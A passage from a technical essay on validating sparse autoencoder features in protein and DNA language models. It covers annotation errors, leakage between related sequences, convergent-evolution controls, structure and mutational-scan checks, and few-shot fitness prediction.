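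Swiss-Prot had error rates near 0% for most families. In three other databases, including TrEMBL, the unreviewed part of UniProtKB, average error rates ranged from about 3% to over 60% depending on the superfamily. These figures are from 2005 and cover families chosen because they were well studied, so they don't give a current error rate for proteins in general. More recently, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations* reported laboratory tests of 122 sequences from one enzyme class, EC 1.1.3.15, and inferred that at least 78% of the class may be misannotated, which suggests that the problem persists in at least some places.

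If a share w of the labels are wrong and a feature is correctly inactive on those proteins, its measured recall is its true recall times 1 − w. With 40% wrong labels, a true recall of 0.8 is measured as 0.48. If a feature responds to the same resemblance that misled the annotators, its errors are counted as correct.

The second case may be common, because 85% of the errors in one of the databases were overpredictions, meaning labels more specific than the evidence supports. In that database, 90% of the sequences labelled as mandelate racemases failed the check. These enzymes belong to the enolase superfamily, whose members share a general architecture but catalyse different reactions. A feature for the whole superfamily could match the mandelate racemase label well, and a validator would then give it far too narrow a name. Using only Swiss-Prot avoids most such errors but leaves far fewer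 sequences.

### When false positives are called discoveries

Some apparent errors are really missing labels, but these are not necessarily discoveries, because another database may already have the label. Simon and Zou describe two such cases. Feature 939 is active on one conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif in the Nudix hydrolases. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the motif annotated in Swiss-Prot. In the exception, B2GFH1, the sequence around the active residue closely resembled the annotated motifs, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for the protein. Feature 436 is active on a stretch of about 80 residues in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a large family of protein-cutting enzymes. It was also active on a protein whose S1 domain is annotated in InterPro but not in Swiss-Prot.

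Both cases are convincing as gaps in Swiss-Prot, especially the Nudix case, where the feature had no other unexplained activations among its top proteins. InterPro confirms that the motif or domain occurs somewhere in the protein, but not that it lies where the feature is active. Its signatures are also sequence patterns, so the agreement is between two pattern detectors, without experimental evidence from either protein. And since InterPro already had the information, the features recovered known facts that Swiss-Prot lacked. For a third feature, Simon and Zou go further and propose binding sites in unannotated enzymes, based on the positions in a single annotated one, but they say these sites need further validation.

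A few confirmed cases say little about the rest of a feature's false positives. If a validator may explain any unlabelled activation as a missing annotation, no feature can ever have low precision, and the score stops testing anything. The explanation has to come with a number. If a share s of the false positives are real, the true precision is

$$P = P_{\text{measured}} + s\,(1 - P_{\text{measured}})$$

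The feature with a measured precision of 0.54 would have a true precision of 0.90 only if 78% of its apparent false positives were correct but missing from the annotations. A validator can check this on a sample of them.

Function prediction offers a rough precedent. In Mousefunc, an early contest for predicting the functions of mouse genes, assessors checked 36 high-scoring apparent false positives by hand and found support in the literature for about 60% of them, according to *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*. If the same share held in the example, the precision would rise from 0.54 to about 0.82. But with only 36 cases, the margin of error on the 60% is about 16 percentage points, and high-scoring predictions are probably right more often than the others.

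### Blind review of a sample

A fairer check starts with a random sample of the false positives rather than the most promising ones. Reviewers who know that the feature was active at a site may look harder for reasons to accept it, so the validator should mix in two kinds of control sites without identifying them. Unlabelled sites where the feature is inactive, taken from similar proteins, show how often reviewers accept a site without the feature, and annotated sites with their labels hidden show how often they recognise a real one.

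If the reviewers accept a share a of the false positives and a share b of the inactive sites, and recognise every real site, the share of false positives that are real is about

$$s = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

Accepting 60% of the false positives and 20% of the inactive sites would give an estimate of 50%. This is slightly too low if a few of the inactive sites are real, because it treats them all as negative.

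The main drawback of expert review is the time it takes. Reviewing 100 sites for a single feature still leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reviewers also depend on the same uneven literature as curators. For an unstudied protein, their only evidence may be its resemblance to other proteins, so they need the option of answering "cannot tell", and the validator should report how often they use it.

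### Testing on later annotations

Predictions can also be checked against annotations added later. In the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a recurring contest, participants predict the functions of proteins before the answers are known, and the organisers score the predictions later. According to *Assigning protein function from domain-function associations using DomFun*, the organisers of the third round compared predictions with the experimental annotations that proteins gained between a start date and an end date, and scored proteins with no earlier experimental annotation separately from those that had some in only part of the Gene Ontology. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* reports that the second round compared 126 methods on 3,681 proteins from 18 species. Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026) report on the fourth round in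 *On the state of protein function prediction*.

Someone validating a feature can use old database releases and doesn't have to wait:

1. Label the features and fix their thresholds using a release from several years ago.
2. List the active positions that had no label in that release. For each, pick a control position in a similarly well-studied protein where the feature is inactive.
3. Count how many positions in each group have since gained the label from an experiment.

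If 46 of 460 false positives gained the label, compared with 5 of 460 controls, the feature clearly marked some positions before they were annotated. The 10% is a lower bound on the share of false positives that are real, because the newer release is also incomplete. *Predicting protein function via downward random walks on a gene ontology* makes this point about its own test on later annotations. The other 414 positions remain undecided.

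Restricting step 3 to experimental annotations matters because curators and automatic rules also copy labels between related proteins. But this restriction leaves few labels to test on, and those are also biased. Phan and colleagues found that 6,800 human proteins gained their first experimental annotation for molecular function between 2013 and 2022, and 43% of them got it only from large experiments, which tend to give uninformative terms. A time split also exposes few wrong labels, since databases seldom correct them. When Schnoes, Brown and colleagues later looked up 111 misannotated sequences again, only three had a corrected annotation.

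Old information can also leak into the test. *RumiFold* discloses one case unusually clearly. The human protein TMEM68 had no experimental annotation of its function before November 2022. In 2023, experiments showed that it makes triacylglycerol, a fat, and that it loses this activity when the histidine at position 130 is mutated. When asked to name the protein's function, the model directed 11% of its attention to that histidine, more than to any of the other 323 residues.

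The researchers had excluded TMEM68 and its relatives from most of the function training. However, annotations for other training proteins dated from 2026, and the final training set contained the cow version of the protein, which is 93% identical but was annotated only with generic membrane terms. They also note that comparing related enzymes would suggest this histidine is the active one, and that across 369 enzymes, attention picked out annotated active sites only about as well as a measure of how deeply a residue is buried. The case concerns the model's attention to one selected protein, so it doesn't validate any SAE feature, but it does show what a report on a time split should disclose.

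### Choosing better-documented proteins and negatives

Another way to reduce the gaps is to score features only on densely annotated proteins. This raises c and brings the measured precision closer to the true precision, but the results then describe only well-studied proteins, so they keep the bias that needed correcting. Some gaps also remain, since *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* found incomplete pathways even in the manually curated annotations of model organisms.

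Recorded negatives avoid the open-world problem. The Gene Ontology lets curators state that a gene product does not have a function, and a feature that is active on such a protein is more likely to be wrong than one active on a protein with no record. But these records are rare, and *Automatic Gene Function Prediction in the 2020's* argues that a reliable set of experimental negatives is unattainable, because a protein may have a function only under certain conditions. Recorded negatives provide a false-positive rate on the proteins that someone has tested, but they can't be used to calculate precision in the usual way, because the ratio of recorded positives to recorded negatives reflects what curators chose to write down.

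Large screens can supply more negatives because they test many genes for the same property, whether or not anyone has studied those genes before. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction*, describe screens that produced new annotations for hundreds of genes. If a screen covers a concept, a validator can score features on all the genes tested, but this works for only a few properties.

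A classifier can also be fitted with unlabelled proteins treated as unknown, as *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* does for function prediction. This method could replace the ordinary linear probe in a feature study, but the fitted probabilities depend on assumptions about how common the function is among the unlabelled proteins. Those assumptions are hard to check when less-studied proteins are more likely to lack annotations.

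### Reporting scores by how well studied a gene is

The easiest way to reveal this bias is to divide the test proteins into groups by number of publications or experimental annotations and report precision, recall and the number of labelled sites for each group. This needs only the existing labels, although the groups of little-studied proteins may be too small for precise scores.

If a feature's precision is 0.9 on the best-studied third of proteins and 0.3 on the least-studied third, curators may have missed most of the sites in the second group, or the feature may really be worse there. Less-studied genes tend to be younger and less conserved, so a protein language model has probably seen fewer related sequences from which to learn their patterns. Reviewing false positives blind in both groups would help to separate the two explanations. If reviewers accept most of the false positives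 in the least-studied group as real sites, missing labels explain the gap, and if they reject most of them, the feature does not generalise to those proteins.

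## Circularity when labels come from sequence similarity

Curators and programs assign most labels in protein databases by copying experimental results from related proteins with similar sequences. Protein language models also learn from similarities between sequences. A feature and a label can therefore agree because both reflect the same sequence pattern, whether or not the protein has the function.

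### How labels spread to relatives

Suppose biochemists have studied five enzymes of a large family. Curators align their sequences with those of other known members and count how often each amino acid occurs at each position. These counts make up a profile, which is the kind of signature that Pfam uses. A program then scores a new sequence by comparing the family's frequencies with those in proteins generally:

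$$S = \sum_j \log_2 \frac{p_j(a_j)}{q(a_j)}$$

Here a_j is the new protein's amino acid at position j, p_j(a_j) is its frequency at that position in the family, and q(a_j) is its frequency in all proteins. About 7% of all amino acids in proteins are glycine, so a glycine at a position where 90% of the family has glycine adds log₂(0.9/0.07), or about 3.7, to the score. Real profiles also allow for insertions and deletions.

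If the total exceeds a threshold, the protein counts as a member of the family and can receive the family's labels. A rule can also mark a residue as an active site if it aligns with a known catalytic residue. Close relatives often share a function, and nobody could test 200 million proteins individually.

The benchmark that *ProtSAE* uses gives a rough idea of how few proteins have direct evidence. It uses a 2021 release of the Gene Ontology and contains the 77,647 Swiss-Prot proteins with experimentally supported annotations. That is about 13% of the entries in today's Swiss-Prot and 0.04% of those in UniProtKB. The current shares are probably somewhat higher, because curators have added experimental results since then. However, the benchmark also accepts two non-experimental evidence codes, TAS (a traceable statement by an author) and IC (a curator's inference).

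### Labels computed from the patterns the model learned

When ESM-2 predicts masked residues well in a protein from a large family, its predictions are close to the frequencies p_j in the family's profile. A feature that responds to these frequencies can match a Pfam label almost perfectly, although neither the feature nor the label depends on any measurement of what the protein does.

When an SAE feature matches a family label assigned by a sequence profile, the match shows that ESM-2 learned the family's pattern from raw sequences and that the SAE isolated it in one direction. But the match is not evidence about function, because the feature and the profile can both wrongly identify a relative as active when it has lost its catalytic activity.

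### Relatives on both sides of the split

Simon and Zou split proteins at random, so relatives can end up on both sides of the split. With two equal halves, a test protein with m relatives in the dataset has at least one in the other half with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is 97% for five relatives. Five is realistic because the proteins with biological-process terms in *ProtSAE*'s benchmark form 9,463 groups of similar proteins with about six members each.

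A high score on such a test set still shows that the feature recognises other members of the families researchers used to choose it, which is enough for anyone annotating those families.

Scores can be much lower on protein families that were not in the training data. *RumiFold* reports results on the VenusX benchmark for probes trained to find labelled residues from ESM-2's activations. The table gives the probes' average precision for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, first when training and test proteins can come from the same families, then when they come from different ones.

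| Label | Families mixed | Families kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Active site | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Binding site | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Conserved site | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Motif | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Domain | 0.61 | 0.51 |

Active-site prediction looks nearly solved when families are mixed, but the probe makes many errors when they are kept apart, although its score of 0.15 is probably still above chance because active-site residues are rare. The smaller fall for domains is not clear evidence of better generalisation, because domains cover far more residues and so have a higher chance level. According to *BioBlobs* (2025), VenusX takes its site annotations from InterPro, so many of the labels are themselves matches to a family's signature, which adds to the problem.

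Relatedness between training and test proteins can also affect which model looks best. On a Gene Ontology benchmark, *RumiFold*'s model had a weighted F1 of 0.683, compared with 0.666 for its strongest competitor. This lead disappeared for test proteins less than 50% identical to any training protein, where the scores were 0.508 and 0.511.

Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, compared the two kinds of split directly. They trained classifiers on the activations of RFdiffusion3, a model that designs proteins, to separate hazardous from harmless proteins. For the stricter split they clustered the sequences at 30% identity and kept each cluster whole. Their text says that AUROC was lower under this split by 0.22 at block 6 and by 0.13 at the later block 12. Their own results table gives smaller gaps:

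| Classifier input | Random split | Homology-clustered split | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 6, raw activations | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Block 6, SAE features | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Block 12, raw activations | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Block 12, SAE features | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

AUROC falls in every row, but the dataset has only 275 protein pairs, and the clustered scores at block 12 vary by more than 0.1 between test folds. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the later layer depends less on family resemblance. The classifiers also combine many features, so the AUROC of a single feature could fall by more or less.

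### Test proteins in the model's training data

Keeping related proteins apart when choosing features does not remove them from the model's training data. ESM-2 trained on a large share of all known protein sequences, including Swiss-Prot proteins and their relatives, and the SAE's training data usually come from the same source. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai et al., 2025) cites a study that traced a model's predictions back to its training data and found that the probability a protein language model assigns to a sequence depends mainly on related training sequences.

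This overlap is less serious than label leakage, because the training data contain sequences but no annotations. A high score shows that the model organised those sequences in a way that matches the label, but the score may not hold for proteins without close relatives in the training data, such as those from poorly sampled branches of life. A validator can search the test proteins against the training set and report the F1 separately for those with many, few and no close matches. Proteins added to databases after the model was trained are a suitable test set only if they also lack close relatives in the training data, since most new entries resemble old ones.

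### Dictionaries trained on the labels

*ProtSAE* reserves some of its features for chosen Gene Ontology terms. It trains a classifier for each term and uses the classifier's weights, with a learned scale, to compute the feature's activation. The feature is therefore a linear probe inside an SAE. If it matches its label, that shows that the training worked and that the layer contains usable information about the term, but not that the term would have had its own direction in an SAE trained without labels.

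An ordinary linear probe is thus a fairer comparison than an unsupervised SAE. *ProtSAE* reports both comparisons using F_max, the highest F1 across all thresholds, with precision and recall averaged over proteins.

| Method | Trained on the labels | F_max | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | No | 0.444 | 0.379 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.537 | 0.522 |
| *ProtSAE* | Yes | 0.579 | 0.487 |

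*ProtSAE*'s F_max is 0.135 higher than the TopK SAE's but only 0.042 higher than the probe's, and the probe does better on the other measure.

It is also unclear whether the splits keep similar proteins apart. *ProtSAE* reports the number of groups of similar proteins in its function benchmark, which suggests a split by group, but the dataset description doesn't state that each group stays within one split. A separate test covers 15 terms and uses, for each, 5,000 UniProtKB proteins that carry the term and 5,000 that don't. It excludes the training proteins, but its description mentions no step to exclude their relatives.

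Excluding the training proteins also affects where the test labels come from. The benchmark already includes the Swiss-Prot proteins with experimental annotations, so most other proteins that carry a term must have received it another way, often copied from a relative that may well be a training protein. The test therefore partly measures how well *ProtSAE* reproduces this copying.

### How many features detect families

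Adams and colleagues looked for family detectors directly. They trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and tested how well each feature predicted membership in InterPro families. They used Swiss-Prot sequences clustered at 30% identity and called a feature family-specific if its F1 exceeded 0.7 at some activation threshold. Sequence-based labels cause no circularity here because the claim is about family membership itself.

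They describe a large subset of the features as family-specific. One is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases (enzymes that break down penicillin and similar antibiotics) but only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. Other features are generic, such as one that responds to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, in many unrelated families.

The balance between the two depends on the SAE as well as the model. Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when they allowed fewer active features per residue or made the dictionary larger. The number of these features peaked in early-to-middle layers and declined in later ones. A statement such as "most features detect families" therefore needs to include the layer, sparsity and dictionary size.

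In *RumiFold*, only about 1% of labelled features are specific to a kind of residue. Some of these are still tied to a group of related proteins, such as the one that marks the KMSKS motif (F1 0.71), a short stretch found in certain enzymes that attach amino acids to RNA. Another residue-specific feature marks signal peptides (F1 0.68), and it is a better candidate for a general property because signal peptides occur in many unrelated proteins.

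### Separating a property from a family

Homology-based splits commonly cluster proteins at 30% sequence identity, but some benchmarks are more lenient. *Learning Protein Structure-Function Relationships through Knowledge-guided Representation Decomposition* (2026) describes ProteinShake, whose sequence-based split often uses a cutoff of 70%, so two proteins that are 60% identical could be on opposite sides of the split. Clustering programs also tend to compare each protein only with one representative of its cluster, so members of different clusters can be more similar than the cutoff. A direct search of the test set against the selection set finds such pairs.

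Distantly related proteins can have less than 30% sequence identity and still share a fold. *ENSEMBITS* (2026) notes that proteins on the two sides of a sequence-based split may share a structural class. Keeping each superfamily on one side of the split is stricter, but some concepts then become untestable because all their examples belong to one superfamily. For such a concept, annotations alone can't distinguish a feature that detects the property from one that detects the superfamily. Validators should report how many of their concepts occur in at least two superfamilies, since only those concepts allow the two kinds of feature to be distinguished.

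UniProt records evidence for individual sites as well as for whole proteins, so a validator can keep only active sites with experimental evidence and drop those that a rule or a curator inferred from similarity. This removes labels that a sequence profile produced. The remaining proteins may still be related, because biochemists often study several members of one family, so this filter works best together with a clustered split.

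As a baseline, one can build a profile for each concept from the selection proteins, run it on the test proteins, and score its matches the same way as the feature's activations. The labels have to come from experiments, because if a profile produced them, a similar profile would score close to 1 and no feature could do better.

The most informative proteins are those on which the feature and the profile disagree. Suppose 200 test proteins have an experimentally confirmed site, the profile finds 150 of them, and a feature finds 140. If 20 of those 140 are proteins the profile missed, the feature may respond to something the profile doesn't capture, even though it finds fewer proteins overall. The feature's false positives among the other proteins without a profile match show whether it could have found those 20 by chance.

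Copying from the most similar known protein is another useful baseline. *RumiFold* reports this baseline for written descriptions of proteins. Copying the description of the training protein with the most similar ESM-C activations scored 33.5 on BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap, compared with 41.0 for the fully trained model.

### Two proteases with one mechanism

Convergent evolution provides the clearest test, because unrelated proteins sometimes evolve the same chemistry. Chymotrypsin, a digestive enzyme in animals, and subtilisin, a bacterial enzyme, independently evolved the same catalytic triad of serine, histidine and aspartate for cutting proteins. The serine attacks the protein chain, the histidine accepts the serine's proton, and the aspartate holds the histidine in position.

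| | Chymotrypsin | Subtilisin |
|---|---|---|
| **Triad, in order along the chain** | His57, Asp102, Ser195 | Asp32, His64, Ser221 |
| **Overall fold** | Two barrels | A sheet between layers of helices |
| **Residues around the serine** | Gly-Asp-**Ser**-Gly-Gly | Gly-Thr-**Ser**-Met-Ala |

A feature that represents the catalytic mechanism should be active on the triad in both the chymotrypsin and subtilisin families, while a family detector should be active on it in only one. An F1 score calculated over both families together can hide this difference. Suppose a test set has 200 relatives of chymotrypsin and 100 of subtilisin, and a feature is active on the catalytic serine of all 200 chymotrypsin relatives and nowhere else. Against the label "catalytic serine", its precision is 1.0, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.80. Calculating recall separately gives 1.0 for the chymotrypsin relatives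 and 0 for the subtilisin relatives, which shows that the feature detects relatives of chymotrypsin, not the mechanism in general.

Activity in both families is not enough either, because the serine in both enzymes comes two places after a glycine, and a 300-residue protein contains one or two such serines by chance. The test therefore needs these ordinary serines as a control.

| What the feature responds to | Catalytic serine in chymotrypsin's relatives | Catalytic serine in subtilisin's relatives | Other serines two places after a glycine |
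|---|---|---|---|
| The chymotrypsin family | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Glycine, any residue, serine | Active | Active | Active |
| The catalytic mechanism | Active | Active | Inactive |

Family members that have lost the catalytic mechanism provide another control. Haptoglobin, a blood protein, is related to chymotrypsin but lacks the catalytic serine and histidine. If a feature is active across chymotrypsin's domain and equally active on haptoglobin, it responds to the family rather than to the catalytic mechanism. Simon and Zou's feature 436, which detects the domain found in chymotrypsin and its relatives, would be easy to test on both haptoglobin and subtilisin.

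An SAE might have one feature for each family and none for the mechanism, even if the model has a shared representation. To check for a shared representation, one can train a linear probe on the catalytic serines of one family and test it on the other. The low cross-family scores for active sites in *RumiFold* suggest that such probes often transfer poorly.

*RumiFold* includes subtilisin among four worked examples. After the researchers changed its catalytic triad and neighbouring residues to alanine, the model no longer listed the enzyme's protein-cutting activity, so the model's answer depends on the right part of subtilisin. But none of the four enzymes is related to chymotrypsin, so the examples can't show whether the model handles both families the same way.

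One pair of families is also a small sample. Many lipases, which break down fats, have a similar triad in a third fold, with the residues in the order serine, aspartate, histidine. Adding them would make an accidental match less likely.

### Related regions in DNA models

Researchers often test DNA models on chromosomes left out of training. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* warns that neither this nor a random split prevents leakage, because similar sequences can lie on different chromosomes. These sequences include duplicated genes and transposable elements such as Alu, which has more than a million copies in the human genome. A feature chosen because it matches enhancer labels on chromosome 1 could also score well on chromosome 14 by detecting copies of one element that often lies in enhancers.

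When a model is trained on many species, the training data may omit a human gene but include its nearly identical chimpanzee version. A stricter method would cluster all genomic windows by similarity, across chromosomes and species, and keep each cluster on one side of the train-test split.

Testing a feature on many genomes also reveals variation that a few examples would miss. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, applied Evo 2's prophage feature f/19746 to every genome in its test set. In some genomes the feature marked the prophages cleanly, but in others its activity was noisy or fell outside them. After clustering, its average Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for chance, 1 for perfect prediction) was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2. Grouping the prophages by their similarity to known phages would show whether relatedness explains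 the variation.

### What family detection supports

Recognising families is real knowledge, so a feature that does this should not lose credit as a description of the model. Parsan and colleagues cite evidence that protein language models rely mainly on stored evolutionary patterns. If so, a family-specific feature may accurately describe how the model works.

Adams and colleagues also found that steering ESM-2 with a family-specific feature changed the predicted sequence least at positions that evolution has conserved. This is consistent with the feature carrying information about the family. But the model's predictions are probably most certain at conserved positions anyway, so the result needs a comparison with the effect of steering with unrelated features of similar strength.

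A high score on sequence-derived labels is evidence that the model has a direction that distinguishes members of a family from other proteins and, if the SAE was unsupervised, that this direction arose without family labels. It isn't evidence that the model represents how the enzyme works, or that the feature can find the same function in an unrelated protein. A feature that is active only on the catalytic serine of chymotrypsin's relatives should therefore be labeled "catalytic serine of chymotrypsin's relatives". The broader label "catalytic serine" would be justified only if the feature also marked the catalytic serine in subtilisin, an unrelated protease.

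## Checking features against structures, mutation scans and perturbation experiments

A feature that marks the catalytic serine only in chymotrypsin's relatives can score well against labels that curators copied among those relatives. Measuring each protein or cell directly avoids this circularity, because the result does not depend on annotations of similar sequences. Experiments can also provide real negatives, within their error, by showing that mutating a residue has no effect.

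| Measurement | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Whether a feature marks a particular shape, or residues that touch each other | Which residues the protein needs for its function |
| Deep mutational scan | Whether a feature marks residues that matter | Why they matter |
| Gene perturbation | Whether a feature connects a regulator to the genes it controls | Which effects are direct |

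### Changing the model and changing the organism

Ablating a feature changes the network, while mutating a protein or silencing a gene changes the organism. Suppose a feature is active on cysteines that appear to hold a zinc ion. Ablating the feature tests whether the model's predictions depend on it, while mutating the cysteines tests whether the protein needs them to bind zinc.

| | Mutating the cysteines in the laboratory destroys zinc binding | Mutating them has no effect on zinc binding |
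|---|---|---|
| **Ablating the feature changes the model's predictions** | The model uses a feature for a real zinc site | The model uses the feature, but the zinc label is wrong |
| **Ablating it changes nothing** | The feature detects a real zinc site, but the model doesn't depend on it | Neither experiment supports the label |

Researchers can also mutate the model's input sequence, as Brixi and colleagues did to find Evo 2's frameshift feature. This shows what activates the feature, but it is evidence about the organism only if someone has measured the effects of the same mutations.

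### Predicting activity from backbone shape

Setlur and colleagues predicted where each feature is active from the shape of the protein's backbone in four steps:

1. Take up to 500 of the proteins that activate the feature most strongly, and download their structures as predicted by AlphaFold.
2. Count a residue as active if its activation is in the top fifth of the feature's non-zero values.
3. Describe each residue by 44 numbers, calculated mostly from the 21-residue window around it.
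4. Train a classifier made of 80 small decision trees to predict the active residues from these numbers, and test it on other proteins.

The numbers include how sharply the backbone bends and twists, how flat the window is, and how many residues from outside the window lie within 8 or 12 ångströms. To calculate the bend at residue i, the method takes the positions **c** of the central carbon atoms and computes

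$$\mathbf{T}_i = \frac{\mathbf{c}_{i+1}-\mathbf{c}_{i-1}}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_{i+1}-\mathbf{c}_{i-1}\rVert} \qquad \kappa_i = \lVert \mathbf{T}_{i-1} \times \mathbf{T}_i \rVert$$

**T**ᵢ is the direction of the chain at residue i, and κᵢ is the sine of the angle by which that direction changes. κᵢ is 0 where the chain is straight and 0.5 where the chain turns by 30 degrees.

Weakly active residues count as negatives, so the classifier must separate a feature's strongest positions from its weaker ones as well as from the rest of the protein. Five of the 44 numbers describe amino-acid composition, such as the share of glycine and proline in the window. A classifier could therefore succeed partly by using sequence, but Setlur and colleagues found that their better classifiers relied mainly on the backbone.

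They also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to metagenomic proteins, most of which lack database labels. At layer 4, 376 of the 10,240 features (under 4%) had a median average precision above 0.5 on these proteins. For these features, the link to shape holds beyond the well-annotated proteins used to train the classifiers.

### Splitting features that share a label

The four features that matched the same histidine kinase/HSP90 domain share a database label, but structures show that they activate in different places. One is active on the two ends of a helix-rich region, another on its middle, a third on the connections between helical regions, and the fourth on the helices that follow. On proteins that activate more than one of these features, about 81% of the comparisons showed no overlap.

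To find such cases automatically, Setlur and colleagues recorded how much each classifier relied on each of the 44 numbers. They called two features distinguishable if the cosine similarity between these lists of importances was below 0.5. The 78% rate at layer 4 comes from 578 groups of features that share an InterPro label. The rate was 59% for 120 groups at layer 2 and 69% for 45 groups at layer 6.

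This criterion can err in both directions. It treats two features as the same if one is active where the chain bends sharply and the other where it runs straight, because both classifiers rely on curvature. It might also treat identical features as distinct, because the 44 numbers include both the mean and the maximum curvature of a window. These usually rise together, so two classifiers for the same shape might each rely on a different one. Training two classifiers for one feature on separate halves of its proteins would show how often this second error occurs. The overlap between the residues where each feature is active is simpler evidence and doesn't require structures.

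### Removing features from contact predictions

Setlur and colleagues then tested whether ESM-2 uses the features they had linked to shape. The smallest ESM-2 can predict which pairs of residues are in contact, but not full structures. Feature f/373 at layer 4 is most closely linked to how far apart in the sequence a residue's spatial neighbours are. They reduced its activation in 11 steps in the 20 proteins that activate it most, and the corresponding measure, calculated from the predicted contacts, shifted steadily with each step.

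A dose-dependent change like this is good evidence that the contact predictions depend on the feature. The direction of the change is less clear, because according to the main text, predicted contacts between residues 13 to 48 positions apart are lost, but in a figure caption, the probability of contacts 25 to 48 positions apart rises.

In a larger experiment, they set 200 features to zero across 947 proteins. As controls, they removed features that were active about as rarely but linked to other aspects of shape. For a significant proportion of the 200 features, removal shifted the linked measure of shape more than removing the controls did. This comparison matters because removing almost any feature disturbs the predictions somewhat.

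These ablations show an effect on predicted contacts, but not on their accuracy. For proteins with known structures, one could count how many correct contacts the model loses. If removing a feature eliminates mainly false contacts, the model uses the feature but would predict contacts more accurately without it.

### The cost of using predicted structures

AlphaFold predicts structures partly from alignments of related sequences. Pairs of positions that change together in these alignments often touch in the folded protein. ESM-2 learns from the same kind of pattern, so a feature could match AlphaFold's predicted geometry where both models make the same mistake.

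To check for this, Setlur and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven proteins with experimental structures. The average precision differed by at most 0.031 between the two sources. The agreement is less informative than it looks, because in five of the seven proteins the predicted and experimental backbones were less than half an ångström apart, so the results could hardly have differed. The useful cases are the two with larger differences:

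| Protein | Distance between backbones | Average precision, AlphaFold | Average precision, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0ADR8 | 1.5 Å | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Q46901 | 5.0 Å | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Neither suggests a problem, but two proteins can't rule one out for thousands of features.

For most Swiss-Prot proteins the risk is probably modest. AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the median for these proteins is about 91. The metagenomic proteins have lower scores, so the transfer results are less reliable. Disordered regions are harder because they have no fixed shape to predict. Validators can drop low-confidence residues and retest their most important features on experimental structures released after AlphaFold's training data were collected.

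### Mutation scans

A structure shows where a residue is, but not whether the protein can do without it. A deep mutational scan measures this directly. A protein of 300 residues has 300 × 19 = 5,700 possible single mutants. Researchers make as many of them as they can and put them into cells that grow or glow only if the protein works. They then sequence the population before and after selecting the successful cells. In a typical growth experiment, the score of variant v is

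$$s_v = \log_2\frac{n_v^{\text{after}}}{n_v^{\text{before}}} - \log_2\frac{n_{\text{wt}}^{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{wt}}^{\text{before}}}$$

where n is the number of sequencing reads and "wt" is the wild type, the unmutated protein. If a variant falls from 1,000 reads to 100 while the wild type stays at 50,000, its score is log₂(0.1), or −3.3.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares such scores with the activity of SAE features. The researchers trained SAEs on ESM-2's activations for wild-type proteins and matched the features to annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". They then gave the model mutated sequences and counted the residue positions where a mutation lowered a matched feature's activation below its wild-type level. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein lost in the scans, although the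 method used no scan data. In five kinase activity assays, the losses of activation were concentrated in subdomain IX, which is known to be important for kinase activity.

This is better evidence than a match with a domain label, because the label covers the whole domain equally, while the scan separates harmful from harmless mutations within it. It supports the claim that the features respond to damage. Whether it also shows that they respond specifically to damaged ATP binding depends on how much of the result conservation explains.

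### What conservation alone would predict

Evolution tends to preserve the residues that a protein needs, so a simple count of amino acids in an alignment already predicts many harmful mutations. With p_j(a) again the frequency of amino acid a at position j in the family, a mutation from a to b has the score

$$C = \log_2\frac{p_j(a)}{p_j(b)}$$

Suppose 90% of the relatives have glycine at a position, 5% have alanine and 0.1% have tryptophan. Changing the glycine to alanine scores 4.2 and changing it to tryptophan scores 9.8, so the second mutation should do more harm.

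ESM-2's predictions contain much the same information. A mutation at a conserved position makes the sequence less typical of its family, which can weaken any feature that responds to the family, whatever the feature's label. Subdomain IX contains an aspartate that nearly all protein kinases share, so a conservation score would also identify that subdomain.

The basic control is to predict the measured scores from conservation alone, then from conservation and the feature counts together, and compare the two predictions on proteins not used for fitting. If conservation alone has a correlation of 0.45 with the measurements and the combination reaches only 0.46, the features add little to what conservation already predicts.

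Two scans of the same protein allow a more precise test. The first scan can measure an enzyme's activity, and the second can measure the amount of enzyme in the cell, which falls if a mutation stops the enzyme from folding. Residues in the active site and in the protein's core can be equally conserved, but mutations at these sites usually affect the two measurements differently.

| Mutations at equally conserved residues | Activity | Amount of protein |
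|---|---|---|
| In the active site | Lost | Mostly unchanged |
| In the core | Lost | Reduced |

A feature for the active site should weaken more for the mutations in the first row. A feature that only follows conservation would weaken equally for both rows.

### Predicting fitness from a few measured variants

A protein engineer may have measurements for only a few dozen variants, and features could help predict the rest. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, tested this on six mutational scans of five proteins. For each scan, they adapted the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 to relatives of the protein and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on activations from one layer of the adapted model. They averaged each feature's activation over the sequence and used these averages to fit a linear model to between 8 and 384 measured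 variants. For comparison, they also fitted linear models using the plain activations from the same layer and using ESM-2's output scores for each amino acid.

The table shows the rank correlation with the measurements, averaged over the six scans, when the training variants are a random sample.

| Variants measured | SAE features | Plain activations | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
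| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
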